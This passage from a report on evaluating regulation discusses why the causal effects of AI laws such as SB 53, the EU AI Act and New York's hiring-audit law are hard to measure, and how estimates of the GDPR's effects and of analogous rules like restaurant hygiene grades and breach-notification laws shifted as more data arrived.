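Cities that banned rent-setting algorithms at different times can also be compared. San Francisco's ban took effect in October 2024, San Diego's in June 2025 and Berkeley's in January 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *Algorithmic Rent Pricing Litigation Expands Under New State and Local Laws* (2026). Berkeley could therefore serve as a comparison for San Francisco for 15 months. The comparison is helped by the cities' shared regional economy, but tenants who cannot afford San Francisco may look in Berkeley, so a change in one city's rents can spread to the other. San Diego is far enough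 away to avoid this problem, but its own ban began only eight months after San Francisco's. If a software company changed its product for landlords everywhere, neither city would reliably show what San Francisco's rents would have been without the ban.

People are already debating the bans without such a study. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The tech ban driving up housing prices* (2026) pointed out that rents had risen 16.9% in a year in San Francisco and 7.3% in New York City, and that both cities have banned these algorithms. Those figures don't show how much rents would have risen without the bans. Cities with a severe housing shortage have more reason to pass a ban, and their rents would probably have risen anyway.

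The same mistake can make regulation look beneficial. *State-Level AI Laws May Drive Adoption of AI Tools*, from the advocacy group ARI, reports that people tend to search for ChatGPT more often in states with more AI laws. A state with a large technology industry could have more of both, without either causing the other.

States without AI laws are also becoming rarer. *Regulating AI* (2026) reports that the number of state AI laws grew from one in 2016 to more than 131 by 2024. A state that makes a good comparison in the first year of a study may pass its own law by the third year.

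### Size and computing thresholds

California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. New York State's RAISE Act, passed in December 2025, requires large AI developers to have safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, according to Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026). In principle, an evaluator could compare developers or models just above such a threshold with those just below it.

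In practice, there are too few models near the limit to compare those just above it with those just below. Only a handful of companies train such models, and they differ in many ways besides size. Developers also choose how much computing power to use. If ten new models used slightly less than 10^26 operations and only one used slightly more, the most likely explanation would be that developers were avoiding the law, and the models on either side would no longer be comparable.

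Spillovers are also likely, because one company often makes models both above and below the rule's threshold. If it writes a safety framework for its largest model and applies the same tests to its smaller ones, both become safer and comparing them shows no difference. Comparing states with and without the rule has the same problem, because a frontier developer normally sells the same model in every state.

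Thresholds are more useful for rules that cover thousands of ordinary employers. If a hiring law applied only to companies with at least 50 staff, there would be many companies on each side of the threshold, and few would turn away a good applicant just to stay at 49. Companies on opposite sides might still share a software vendor, so the spillover from Local Law 144 could recur.

### The AI Act's staggered dates

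Each duty in the AI Act starts on the same day in every member state, so France cannot serve as a comparison for Germany. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) faced this problem at a company that had pushed all its software developers to use AI. Because the mandate applied to everyone from the same date, the researchers could not separate its direct effect from other company-wide changes at the time. They used the different dates on which individual developers began using AI to estimate the effect of the tools instead of the mandate.

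The AI Act has different dates for different systems. Until 2 December 2026, for example, only newly launched image generators had to mark their output. A researcher who saved images from new and older generators during the four-month grace period could compare how often each group's images were marked. But a company that builds a marking system for its new product may well add it to its old one too, in which case the difference between the groups would understate the rule's effect.

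The next opportunity begins in December 2027, when the high-risk duties start to apply to AI used in hiring and credit scoring, eight months before they apply to AI in products such as machinery. The two groups of systems differ so much that an evaluator would need a measure common to both, perhaps the time it takes to fix a reported fault, and at least a year of earlier data to check that the groups were following the same trend. Makers of the later group will also be preparing for their own deadline. If that leads them to fix faults faster in early 2028, the law will have improved the comparison group too.

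An evaluator might also compare hiring tools released shortly before the December date with those released shortly after, but the exemption for older systems gives companies a reason to time their releases around the law.

Comparing Europe with the rest of the world has the same main difficulty for the AI Act as for the GDPR. *Between Innovation and Oversight* (2025) describes an expectation among researchers that multinational companies will follow the AI Act's standards outside Europe too, known as the "Brussels Effect". If a company sells one product worldwide and improves it because of the Act, users in Paris and Chicago benefit equally, and difference-in-differences estimates an effect of zero. Researchers should therefore first check whether the European and American versions of a product differ. If they are the same, an interrupted time series of the worldwide product is probably the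 best option, although AI products change so often that a stable trend is hard to find.

### Matched applications and random inspections

Researchers can measure discrimination directly by sending employers pairs of fictitious applications that are identical except for a detail such as the applicant's name. If the applications with men's names receive more replies, the difference is unlikely to come from qualifications. These tests cover the whole hiring process, including any human recruiter, and do not depend on what an employer publishes. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) takes a related approach to the software employers use to handle applications.

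Matched applications alone show whether employers discriminate, but not whether a law has changed that. Researchers have to run the test before and after the law, in places with and without it. Suppose the gap in replies between men and women falls from 4 percentage points to 2 in Denver after Colorado's law begins to apply, and from 4 to 3 in Salt Lake City over the same period. The law's estimated effect is (2 − 4) − (3 − 4) = −1 percentage point.

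It is too late to do this for the start of Local Law 144. Colorado's new law begins on 1 January 2027, and companies must comply with California's regulations on automated decisions from the same day, so a first round of applications would have to go out in December 2026. The tests should record whether each employer is local or national, because a national chain that changes its software for Colorado will probably change it in Utah as well. The Salt Lake City figures would then improve along with Denver's. Local employers are a cleaner comparison if they don't all buy from the same vendor.

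Random inspection would be more practical in New York, now that DCWP has more staff. Imagine that DCWP listed 400 employers that had published no audit and chose 200 of them at random to inspect. If 30% of the inspected employers and 10% of the others had published an audit a year later, the inspections would have raised the publication rate by 20 percentage points. Researchers have used random assignment to test changes to pollution auditing in the Indian state of Gujarat.

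However, some employers that DCWP did not inspect might publish an audit because they had heard about a competitor's inspection, or because a vendor they shared with an inspected employer had prepared one. That would improve compliance but make the inspections look less effective than they were. DCWP could reduce the problem by randomly selecting whole industries, or groups of employers with the same vendor, for inspection, but it would then have fewer independent units to compare.

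Experiments can also test the content of a rule before anyone passes it. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) tested AI labels on a nationally representative sample. People judged content less accurate when it carried an AI label, but the label did not affect their support for the policy the content discussed. This experiment can help legislators predict how labels would affect readers, but not how many companies would obey a law requiring them.

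### What studies of AI rules have found so far

The closest thing to a causal study of AI-specific laws came out in November 2026. No comparable study of Local Law 144 or the EU AI Act seems to have appeared by early December.

*Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026) examines the laws on AI in elections that 26 US states passed between 2019 and 2025. These laws either ban deceptive AI-generated content or require campaigns to disclose it. The researchers collected text and images from the campaign websites, emails and X posts of candidates who ran between 2023 and 2025. They then used AI-detection software to score each candidate from 0 (no AI content) to 1 (only AI content).

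Their results depended on how they compared candidates. In a model that partly compared candidates in different states, those under a disclosure law scored about 6% higher than those under no law, and those under a ban scored about 15% higher. A reader could mistake these gaps for evidence that the laws encouraged AI use. The researchers then used a form of difference-in-differences, comparing candidates before and after their own state's law while allowing for nationwide changes from year to year. Across all offices, the estimate was −0.018 on a transformed scale, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.059 to 0.023. That interval is compatible with a modest fall, no change or a small rise.

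Candidates for federal office produced less AI content under a state law (estimate −0.035, interval −0.064 to −0.005). Gueorguieva and colleagues caution that this is not evidence that the laws caused the difference. Another reason for doubt is that regular federal elections took place only once in those three years, in 2024, so any comparison of a state's federal candidates before and after its law has to rely on a few special elections. The results also do not show that the laws affected federal candidates more than state candidates, for whom the estimate was similar (−0.026) but less precise.

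The measure is also a poor match for what the laws cover. Nearly all of them target "materially deceptive" content, and most apply only in the last 30 to 120 days before an election. The researchers counted every kind of AI content and collected posts on X from five months before the election. A law could therefore stop every deceptive fake and leave the total almost unchanged. One state's law may also affect content in other states, because a consultant who works for candidates in several states may follow the strictest state's law for all of them.

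Studies of changes in companies' own policies have produced larger estimates. In August 2023 the crowdfunding site Kickstarter began requiring creators to disclose their use of AI. *How to Disclose?* (Wang and Liang, 2026) compared AI-related projects with others on the site, using data from the year before and the year after the change. The two groups had followed similar trends in the year before. Afterward, funds raised by AI-related projects fell by 39.8% relative to the others, and the number of backers fell by 23.9%.

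Those figures may overstate the harm to AI projects. Backers who avoided an AI project may have funded another project on the same site instead, in which case the shift would be counted twice, as with the start-up investments. Some of the fall may also be unrelated to disclosure. Wang and Liang used keywords to identify AI-related projects. These made up about 15% of their sample, but only about 6% of the projects after the change carried a disclosure. If the public was becoming more suspicious of AI during that year, projects that mentioned AI would have lost backers even without the new policy.

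Reversing a rule provides a stronger test of its effect. *The Efficiency Costs of Information Assurance in AI-Enabled Labor Markets* (2025) studied how LinkedIn began using members' data to train AI, restricted the practice in Hong Kong, and later restored it. Compared with firms in Singapore, firms in Hong Kong saw their hiring outcomes improve, worsen and recover in step with these changes. An unrelated event could easily coincide with one of the three changes, but is much less likely to match all of them.

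Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023 shows how much an early estimate can change. The economists Kreitmeir and Raschky compared programmers in Italy with programmers in other European countries, using records from the code-sharing site GitHub. Their first version, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), appeared within weeks and found that Italian users released less software in the first two working days of the ban, then quickly recovered. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which replaced it a year later, separated programmers by experience. It found that less experienced programmers had briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones had become less productive at routine tasks.

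## How estimates of the GDPR's effects changed over time

The GDPR has applied since 25 May 2018, much longer than any of the AI rules. It gives people rights over the data that companies hold about them and requires companies to have a legal reason, often the person's consent, to use that data. Researchers have measured its effects over periods from one week to about two years, and their findings differ greatly with the period.

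| Time since May 2018 | What the data showed | What an evaluator might have concluded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | Websites used 15% fewer outside technology vendors | The law sharply reduces data sharing |
| 3 months | Websites had lost about 5% of their visits | Cookie banners are a minor nuisance |
| 4 months | EU start-ups made 18% fewer investment deals a week, relative to US ones | The law is choking off investment |
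| 7 months | Websites used as many vendors as before | The law has stopped working |
| 18 months | Websites had lost about 10% of their visits | The cost to websites is twice what it seemed |
| Second year | EU firms stored 26% less data in the cloud, relative to US firms | Firms are changing how they work after all |

In practice, evaluators would have had to wait longer, because research takes time. The data behind the last row end in March 2020, but the researchers were still revising their paper in 2026.

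### A fall that disappeared within seven months

Websites rely on outside companies, called vendors, to sell advertising space, count visitors and host videos, and many of these vendors receive personal data. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, recorded which vendors more than 27,000 popular websites used during 2018, loading each site as a visitor in France would. The average site used 14.5 vendors just before the GDPR's compliance deadline and 12.4 a week after it. Three-quarters of that drop came within days of the deadline. By the end of the year, the average had returned to its pre-GDPR level.

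Although the average number of vendors had returned to about its old level by the end of 2018, the GDPR's effect had probably shrunk from 15% to around 3%, not to zero. Websites had been adding vendors at about 6% a year. If that had continued without the GDPR, the average would have risen from 14.54 to about 14.54 × 1.03 = 15.0, but it was about 14.6. This estimate is rough because it extends one year's growth rate and the study had no comparison group. Websites also still used 6% fewer advertising vendors than before the GDPR. Regulators had criticised this category most, and websites had cut it most in the first week (by 24%).

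Johnson and colleagues considered several explanations for the rebound. Websites that installed a tool for requesting consent may have felt free to add vendors again, but only about 5% of sites installed one between the first week and the end of the year. Those sites added about 0.55 vendors each, which is 0.03 vendors per site when averaged over all sites, or 1.4% of the rebound. Ordinary growth could account for about a fifth of the rebound, and vendors that left the market and then came back account for only 2%.

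The researchers suspect that websites also stopped expecting punishment, because regulators criticised the industry throughout this period but fined nobody. They found that websites used fewer vendors when more people were searching for the GDPR online, and these searches peaked around the deadline. That is weak evidence, since searches reflect public interest more than the risk of a fine. Later falls in vendor use are stronger evidence. They came in autumn 2020, when the advertising industry revised its standard for consent, and in spring 2021, when a French enforcement deadline arrived.

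However, most of the rebound came from websites adding vendors they had not used before the GDPR. By the end of the year, they had restored only a third of the connections they cut in the first week.

Early data suggested that the GDPR had reduced competition. Websites were more likely to keep large vendors, especially Google and Facebook, than small ones, so a standard index of market concentration rose by 17% in the first week. That rise had also disappeared by the end of 2018, except among advertising vendors.

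Whether the law's effect lasted also depends on the measure. *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data* (Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, 2020) followed more than 110,000 websites from May 2017 to November 2018. The number of outside companies that websites contacted fell at first, but its long-run growth hardly changed. Third-party cookies, small files that let an outside company recognise a visitor, fell and stayed down. These cookies are closer to what the law is meant to control, but websites also began to use more cookies of their own, which may have replaced some of the lost tracking.

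Later studies suggest the GDPR continued to limit tracking. In the tracker study, which ran to the end of 2019, regulated publishers had more trackers than before the law but fewer than they would probably have had without it. For *Global Web, Local Privacy?*, Yu, Yin and Zimmeck (2026) visited 525 globally popular websites from ten countries and found 50.5% fewer tracker connections from the EU countries than from the others. This is a snapshot, so it cannot show when the gap opened or how much of it is due to the GDPR rather than the EU's separate cookie rules.

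### Two effects that grew

Miller, Skiera and Schmitt (2024), in *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage*, studied visits to 6,387 popular websites. They used a form of synthetic control, built from similar sites and users that the law did not cover. Their published figures are averages over the whole period since May 2018. The last column of this table gives rough estimates for each separate period, calculated from those averages.

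| Months since May 2018 | Average effect on visits since the start | Approximate effect since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −4.88% | −4.9% |
| 6 | −7.22% | −9.6% |
| 9 | −9.07% | −12.8% |
| 12 | −9.57% | −11.1% |
| 18 | −10.02% | −10.9% |

For example, if visits fell by 7.22% on average over six months and by 4.88% over the first three, the average fall for months four to six must be about (6 × 7.22 − 3 × 4.88) / 3 = 9.6%. The calculation is approximate because the researchers fitted a separate model for each period, but it agrees with their finding that the effect peaked in months seven to nine. The running average kept rising after that only because the small early effect made up a shrinking share of it. An evaluator who read just the middle column could easily think the damage was still growing after 18 months.

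A three-month study would have underestimated the GDPR's effect on website traffic and might also have led researchers to the wrong cause. The loss of traffic grew over time, increasingly because websites had fewer visitors. The number of unique visitors was down by 0.8% over the first three months and by 6.6% over 18 months, while visits per person barely changed over the longer period. If people had been leaving because cookie banners annoyed them, the loss should have been greatest when the banners appeared and then faded as people got used to them.

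Miller and colleagues think it is more likely that websites found it harder to attract new visitors with targeted advertising, and that news about enforcement reminded people how much data websites collect. The peak coincided with a €50 million fine that the French regulator imposed on Google, which fits their explanation but cannot prove it.

The effect also varied widely between websites. After 18 months, 55% of websites had significantly fewer visits because of the GDPR, but 24% had significantly more. The smallest tenth of websites lost 21% of their visits, while the largest tenth lost 9%.

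Some of the loss may have been recorded only because people who refused tracking no longer appeared in the data. Miller and colleagues therefore treat their estimates as an upper limit, although they found a similar fall in data that did not depend on consent. An earlier study they cite found 11.7% fewer recorded page views after four months, but estimated the real fall at between zero and 8.1%.

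The GDPR's effect on how much data companies keep also grew over time. Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, used a large cloud-computing provider's records to compare about 16,000 EU firms with a similar number of US firms. Relative to the US firms, the EU firms stored 12.9% less data in the first year and 25.7% less in the second. (These are differences on a logarithmic scale; the second is equivalent to about 23% less data.) They also used 15.4% less computing power in the second year. The EU firms may not have deleted any data, since their storage may just have grown more slowly.

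The delay probably reflects how long it took companies to change their systems. Demirer and colleagues cite a survey in which only 10% of firms expected to comply before the deadline. When the researchers added data up to early 2021, the effect seemed to level off after about two and a half years, but by then the pandemic and a new Californian privacy law made the GDPR's effect hard to isolate. The researchers also could not see what the data contained, so a fall in storage is only indirect evidence that companies held less personal data.

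In an earlier version of the paper, Demirer, Jiménez-Hernández and colleagues (2023) estimated the same falls of 26% in storage and 15% in computing.

### An estimate that changed with each version

The best-known early finding on the GDPR concerned venture capital, the money that investors put into young companies in return for a share of ownership. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) appeared in November 2018, less than six months after the law began to apply, and covered about four months of deals made under it. The paper estimated that, relative to the United States, the number of weekly deals in the EU had fallen by 17.6% and the amount raised in an average deal by 39.6%.

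Within weeks, the technology think tank ITIF (2018) reported that venture capital for EU technology firms had "fallen by more than 50 percent". The two estimates together imply a fall of about that size, since 0.824 × 0.604 = 0.498. But the combined figure carries the uncertainty of both, and four months is a very short time to judge investments that take months to negotiate. Investors who were waiting to see how the law worked could also have returned later.

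The research then went through several more versions:

| Version | End of data | Main estimate |
|---|---|---|
| November 2018 | September 2018 | 17.6% fewer weekly deals; average deal 39.6% smaller |
| August 2021 | April 2019 | 26.1% fewer monthly deals |
| June 2025 | December 2019 | 20.6% fewer monthly deals led by US investors; no statistically significant fall for EU investors |
| Latest version of the 2025 paper | 2019 | 19.2% fewer funding rounds with US investors and no EU investors, in industries that rely heavily on data |

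The first two rows come from two versions of one paper, which the journal *Marketing Science* published as *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment*. The published version found more missing deals than the first, but its data covered a longer period and showed a larger effect in the first six months than in the following six, according to a press release from its publisher, INFORMS (*GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds*, 2021). Investment in consumer-facing companies had fallen before May 2018, which suggests that some investors anticipated the law.

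The other two rows come from a second line of work, which began with Jia, Jin and Wagman (2019), *GDPR and the Localness of Venture Investment*, which examined whether the law had a larger effect on investors who were far from the company they were funding. By June 2025 this had become Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025), *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, working paper 33909 of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a US research organisation. It found a clear fall in deals led by US investors. The estimated 13% fall for EU investors was too imprecise to rule out no change. NBER's summary, *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025), adds that the US investors' retreat eased over time.

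The latest version, by Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025), keeps the paper's title and number but switches to a method called a triple difference. It compares industries that rely heavily on data with other industries, in both Europe and the United States. Suppose, with invented figures, that deals in data-heavy industries fall by 30% in Europe and 5% in the United States. An ordinary difference-in-differences estimate would attribute a fall of 25 percentage points to the GDPR. If deals in other industries also fell by 15% in Europe and 5% in the United States, then 10 of the 25 points look like a general European slump. The triple difference subtracts those 10 points, leaving 15. It would subtract too much if the GDPR had also discouraged investment in the other industries.

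The estimates of 18%, 26% and 19% cover different deals, investors and industries, so they don't show that the effect grew and then shrank. The finding that investment in EU start-ups fell relative to the United States has lasted, most consistently for US investors and companies that depend on data, but the claim that investment halved has not.

An early estimate can also be repeated years later as if it were current. ITIF (2025) wrote that venture investment in European technology firms had fallen by 26% relative to the United States since the GDPR. That matches the figure in the 2021 paper, which counted deals, not the money invested, and covered only the first 11 months after the GDPR took effect.

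### Fines that came years after the duties

Most of these studies measured the effects of the GDPR when regulators had barely begun to enforce it. The Commission acknowledged in 2019 that enforcement needed to be stronger. The French fine on Google was an early exception, but no regulator fined a website over cookies until December 2020, two and a half years after the GDPR began to apply. That month, France fined Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million. The vendor study's data end two years before those fines.

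One reason for the delay was a lack of resources. In a 2020 survey by the EU's central privacy regulator, 21 of 30 national authorities said they did not have enough staff, money or technical means. Another reason was the rule that a multinational company deals mainly with the regulator in the country where it has its EU headquarters, which for Google and Meta is Ireland. Johnson notes that France avoided this rule by using its national privacy law.

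By September 2022, regulators had issued 1,279 public fines under the GDPR, worth €2 billion. Most were €10,000 or less, but seven large fines on Amazon, Meta and Google made up much of the total and raised the average to €1.6 million. In May 2023, five years after the GDPR took effect, Meta received a record €1.2 billion fine for processing European users' data in the United States. Yu and colleagues report that by March 2026, EU regulators had issued 833 fines, worth about €3 billion, just for using data without an adequate legal basis.

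An evaluation that ended in 2019 is therefore good evidence of how companies respond to a new duty and the threat of a large fine, but poor evidence of how they respond once competitors have paid one. Demirer and colleagues tried to measure the difference by comparing countries with strict and lenient regulators. Firms under stricter regulators reduced their data storage by an extra 2.4 percentage points in the first year and 6.3 in the second, but neither difference was statistically significant.

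### The Commission's reviews in 2020 and 2024

The GDPR requires the Commission to report on how the law is working every four years, starting by 25 May 2020. The first report, published in June 2020, concluded that the law had met its objectives of protecting people's data and letting data move freely within the EU. That is hard to reconcile with its other conclusion, that it was too early to be definite about how the law was being applied. It probably was too early, since no website had yet paid a fine over cookies and the main studies of the law's second year had not appeared.

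In its second report, in July 2024, the Commission again judged that the law had brought important results for people and businesses. It called for stronger enforcement, more help for small companies and more consistent interpretation between countries. After six years, it had much more evidence of what regulators did, including fines of about €4.2 billion.

Both reports drew largely on information from regulators, governments and interested groups, along with surveys in which about 70% of people had heard of the GDPR. This information is useful for monitoring, but it does not show what would have happened without the law. A similar review in 2028 will have longer records of fines and complaints, but it will be just as difficult to attribute any improvement in privacy to the GDPR.

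### The right concerning automated decisions

Article 22 is the part of the GDPR closest to the new AI laws. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that a computer makes alone, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company can still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can ask a human to step in, give their view and contest the decision.

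The EU's 1995 data protection directive had a similar provision, but it remained unclear what counts as a decision made by a computer alone. Courts needed years to settle even basic cases. In 2021 a court in Amsterdam largely rejected claims by Uber drivers that software had dismissed them. In April 2023 an appeal court found that some of the dismissals were automated decisions, because the human involvement was little more than symbolic.

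The EU's Court of Justice gave its first ruling on Article 22 on 7 December 2023, five and a half years after the GDPR began to apply. The case concerned SCHUFA, Germany's main credit-rating agency, which calculates how likely people are to repay a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it.

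The ruling closed a gap that would have made the right easy to avoid. If only the bank's final step counted, the bank could have said that an employee had approved the result, and the agency could have said that it had decided nothing. People can still dispute how much reliance is enough, just as they can dispute how heavily a New York employer weighs a hiring score.

In February 2025, the court also ruled on a case in which an Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. It decided that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system used their data to reach the result. A company cannot meet this duty by handing over a complex formula, and if it claims that the details are a trade secret, a regulator or court must weigh that claim against the person's rights.

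Anyone studying compliance with Article 22 in 2020 would have had to guess whether it covered credit scores. A credit agency could have counted as compliant in that study and non-compliant in a 2024 one without changing its practices. To compare the two years, an evaluator would need to keep the 2020 records and reclassify them under the court's later definition.

It is also hard to find out how many people use the right, because the GDPR does not require companies to report how often customers ask for a human review or how often the review changes the result. Court cases and complaints show only the disputes that went furthest. As with New York's hiring law, a low number may just mean that people do not know software rejected them.

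The text of the right may also change. In November 2025, alongside its proposal to delay parts of the AI Act, the Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 to make clear that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. Any evaluation would need to measure the effects of this change from the date it took effect. The UK, which kept the GDPR's rules when it left the EU, has already passed a law that allows more automated decisions, provided that companies offer safeguards. Since both places started with the same text, the UK could serve as a comparison for the EU, although British companies must still follow the EU's version when they make decisions about EU customers.

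### Why researchers measured costs first

Johnson's review found that most economic research up to 2023 showed the GDPR harming companies. Fewer studies examined its effects on consumers, largely because, according to Johnson, those effects are hard to measure. This imbalance in the research does not show that the GDPR's harms outweighed its benefits.

Researchers can estimate costs to companies from records kept for other reasons. Investors' databases list deals, cloud providers keep bills, and market research firms count visits to websites. These records began before May 2018, so researchers had a baseline without planning for one, and many are available within weeks. Within the law's first year, Jia and colleagues could therefore publish an estimate of lost investment and a projection of between 3,604 and 29,819 lost jobs.

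The benefits to people are mostly things that did not happen, such as a leak of medical records that a company no longer kept. These benefits leave no financial record, and a person whose data stayed private cannot know that the law was responsible. Some benefits also come late. If a company stores less data in 2020, people may not benefit until 2025, when criminals break into its systems and find less to steal.

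Researchers have some evidence of benefits. Surveys have asked people how much they value their data rights and how much control they feel they have, and studies of websites have found that data collection fell. But the same finding can count as a harm or a benefit. When websites drop advertising vendors, the vendors lose business but visitors gain privacy. A fall in visits hurts websites, but some of it may come from people who saw what a site collected and chose to leave.

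Johnson also cites modelling work suggesting that consumers lost out because the GDPR discouraged the development of new products. That harm is hard to observe because the products were never built.

Early verdicts on the GDPR were therefore likely to be too negative, even though a few early signs, such as the drop in vendors, were too positive. An evaluator can partly correct for this by calculating how large the unmeasured benefits would have to be to outweigh the measured costs. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the GDPR raised production costs in the industries they studied by between 0.1% and 0.6%, or €18.1 billion a year. That is about €35 a year for each of the roughly 510 million people in the EU and the UK. The researchers do not estimate the benefits, and they leave out other costs, such as lost innovation. Counting only the costs they measured, the law would be worth having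 if the average person valued the extra privacy at more than about €35 a year.

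## How long similar rules in other fields took to show results

The GDPR's measured effects took between a week and two years to appear, but it is a single law. Rules on restaurants, factories and company accounts have longer records, though one of the best-known early findings turned out to be wrong. Researchers have tested two of these rules in randomised trials.

### Restaurant hygiene grades

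In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of unsanitary restaurant kitchens. A month later the county passed a disclosure rule, which took effect on 16 January 1998. After each hygiene inspection, the restaurant received a card with its grade, normally A, B or C, to display in its window. Some cities in the county at first let restaurants choose whether to display the card.

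Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), followed 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998. The average inspection score rose from about 75 out of 100 to about 90, but the county had also changed how inspectors calculated scores. Jin and Leslie attribute about 8 points of the rise to a scoring change in July 1997, about 2 to another in March 1998, and 4.4 to mandatory display of the grade cards. The cards' effect grew from the first quarter of 1998 to the second and then stayed level, so it appeared in full in less than six months. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not depend on its score. Once display was mandatory, revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and by 0.7% at those with a B.

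The study became famous for another result, a 20% fall in hospital admissions for foodborne illness compared with the rest of California. Nearly 30 jurisdictions, from New York City to South Korea, adopted restaurant grading after its publication. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) reports that officials or commentators cited the illness finding in support of grading in 61% of the policy debates it identified.

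The finding did not survive their re-analysis. The original hospital data covered 1995 to 1999, and Ho and colleagues extended them to 1983–2009. The longer series revealed that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had hit Southern California and peaked at about the time the original data began. The main cause appears to have been a single large egg ranch. As the outbreak faded, illness fell across the region, including in Orange County, which had no restaurant grades:

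| Reported salmonella cases per 100,000 people | Los Angeles County | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (grades begin in Los Angeles) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Ho and colleagues then ran a placebo test, applying the same calculation to places where the rule did not change. They found the same apparent effect in the rest of Southern California. The original calculation also relied on the assumption that foodborne and other digestive illnesses followed the same trend outside Los Angeles, but one was falling and the other rising. After the researchers corrected this and compared Los Angeles with its southern neighbours, the estimated effect was close to zero.

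In a reply under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion by pointing out that admissions had still fallen relative to central and Northern California. They suggested that the grades might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) answered in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness* that such a spillover should have been strongest in Los Angeles and spread slowly, because inspectors needed months to visit more than 20,000 restaurants. But the original method finds an equally large effect across the whole region from the first quarter of 1998, which makes the outbreak a much better explanation than a spillover.

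The correction came 21 years after the rule began, but Jin and Leslie could have caught the problem without waiting longer. Handan-Nader and Ho found that two more years of data from before the rule were enough to expose it, and those data were available when Jin and Leslie did their work.

A later randomised trial produced similar evidence. King County, which includes Seattle, introduced restaurant ratings in 2017. Because the whole county had to have ratings that year, Handan-Nader, Ho and Elias (2020), in *Feasible Policy Evaluation by Design*, divided it into four areas and randomised the order in which they started. They found no appreciable effect on foodborne illness, hospital admissions or food handling. The trial could easily have missed an effect that took years to build up, because every area soon had ratings, leaving none for comparison.

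The King County study also casts some doubt on whether the higher scores in Los Angeles reflected better hygiene. It found signs that inspectors became less likely to record critical violations once ratings depended on them, even where kitchens had not changed. Jin and Leslie had used the fall in illness to argue that hygiene in Los Angeles had really improved and inspectors had not just become more lenient. Without that fall, the higher scores could reflect either better hygiene or more lenient inspectors.

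The Los Angeles restaurant grades are a good guide to how fast AI companies can raise a published score, and they also show why the score should not be treated as the outcome. They are of little use for predicting how reliable the score will be, because a county inspector graded the restaurants, while AI developers mostly write their own disclosures.

### Data breach notification

US laws on data breaches are a closer match for incident-reporting duties such as the one in California's SB 53. They require a company that loses personal data to tell the people affected, so that those people can protect their accounts and the company has a reason to improve its security. California's law came first, in 2003, and 45 states had one by the end of 2009.

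Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, used these different dates to compare states with and without a law. They estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1%. Their estimate had changed as they added more years of data. The 2008 version, with data up to 2006, found no statistically significant effect. With data up to 2007, the estimated reduction was about 2%, according to the security writer Bruce Schneier in *State Data Breach Notification Laws*. A later draft, with data up to 2009, estimated a 5.7% reduction.

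The first version probably came too early, because 27 of the 28 states with a law by the end of 2006, all except California, had adopted theirs within the previous two years. The later increase in the estimate could still be partly due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval around the 5.7% figure (1.7% to 9.8%) includes the earlier 2%.

In the same draft, Romanosky and colleagues estimated the effect by the age of the law. Identity theft was 1.7% lower after six months, 3.1% lower after a year and 2.4% lower after 18 months, but only the one-year figure was statistically significant. They suggest that people may have taken more care for a while and then grown used to the letters. The figures only weakly support this, because the gap between 3.1% and 2.4% is well within the margin of error. A year is a reasonable estimate of the delay, but the study does not show whether the effect lasted.

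The size of the effect is also doubtful. The researchers describe it as a fall in theft caused by breaches, but the draft's calculation uses all the identity theft that victims reported to the Federal Trade Commission. According to the draft, breaches caused at most about 30% of known cases. To lower the total by 5.7%, the laws would have had to prevent at least 5.7 / 30 = 19% of breach-related cases. That is a large share to prevent by sending letters, since one survey found that 44% of identity theft victims had ignored theirs.

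Later studies disagree with each other. *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* examined the laws that states passed between 2003 and 2018 and found no fall in the number or size of breaches. *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification* found that companies had fewer breaches once a law covered them, and were more likely to appoint executives with IT expertise and fix weaknesses in their IT controls. The reporting effect makes breach counts hard to interpret.

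Differences between the laws may explain some of the disagreement. Kesari (2024) compared their provisions using data on identity theft since 2000 and a version of the synthetic control method. According to his abstract, as reproduced by the consumer group Public Citizen, the basic duty to notify consumers had a small effect. Requiring companies to notify a state regulator as well reduced reports of identity theft by about 10%, while laws that also covered low-risk breaches increased them by 4%.

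Kesari's result is mildly encouraging for SB 53, under which incident reports go to the state rather than the public. But breach laws were far easier to study than AI rules. Victims filed an average of about 239,000 identity theft reports a year between 2002 and 2009, and nearly every state adopted the same kind of law on its own date. Frontier AI has neither a comparable number of reports nor a comparable series of state laws.

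### Pollution audits in Gujarat

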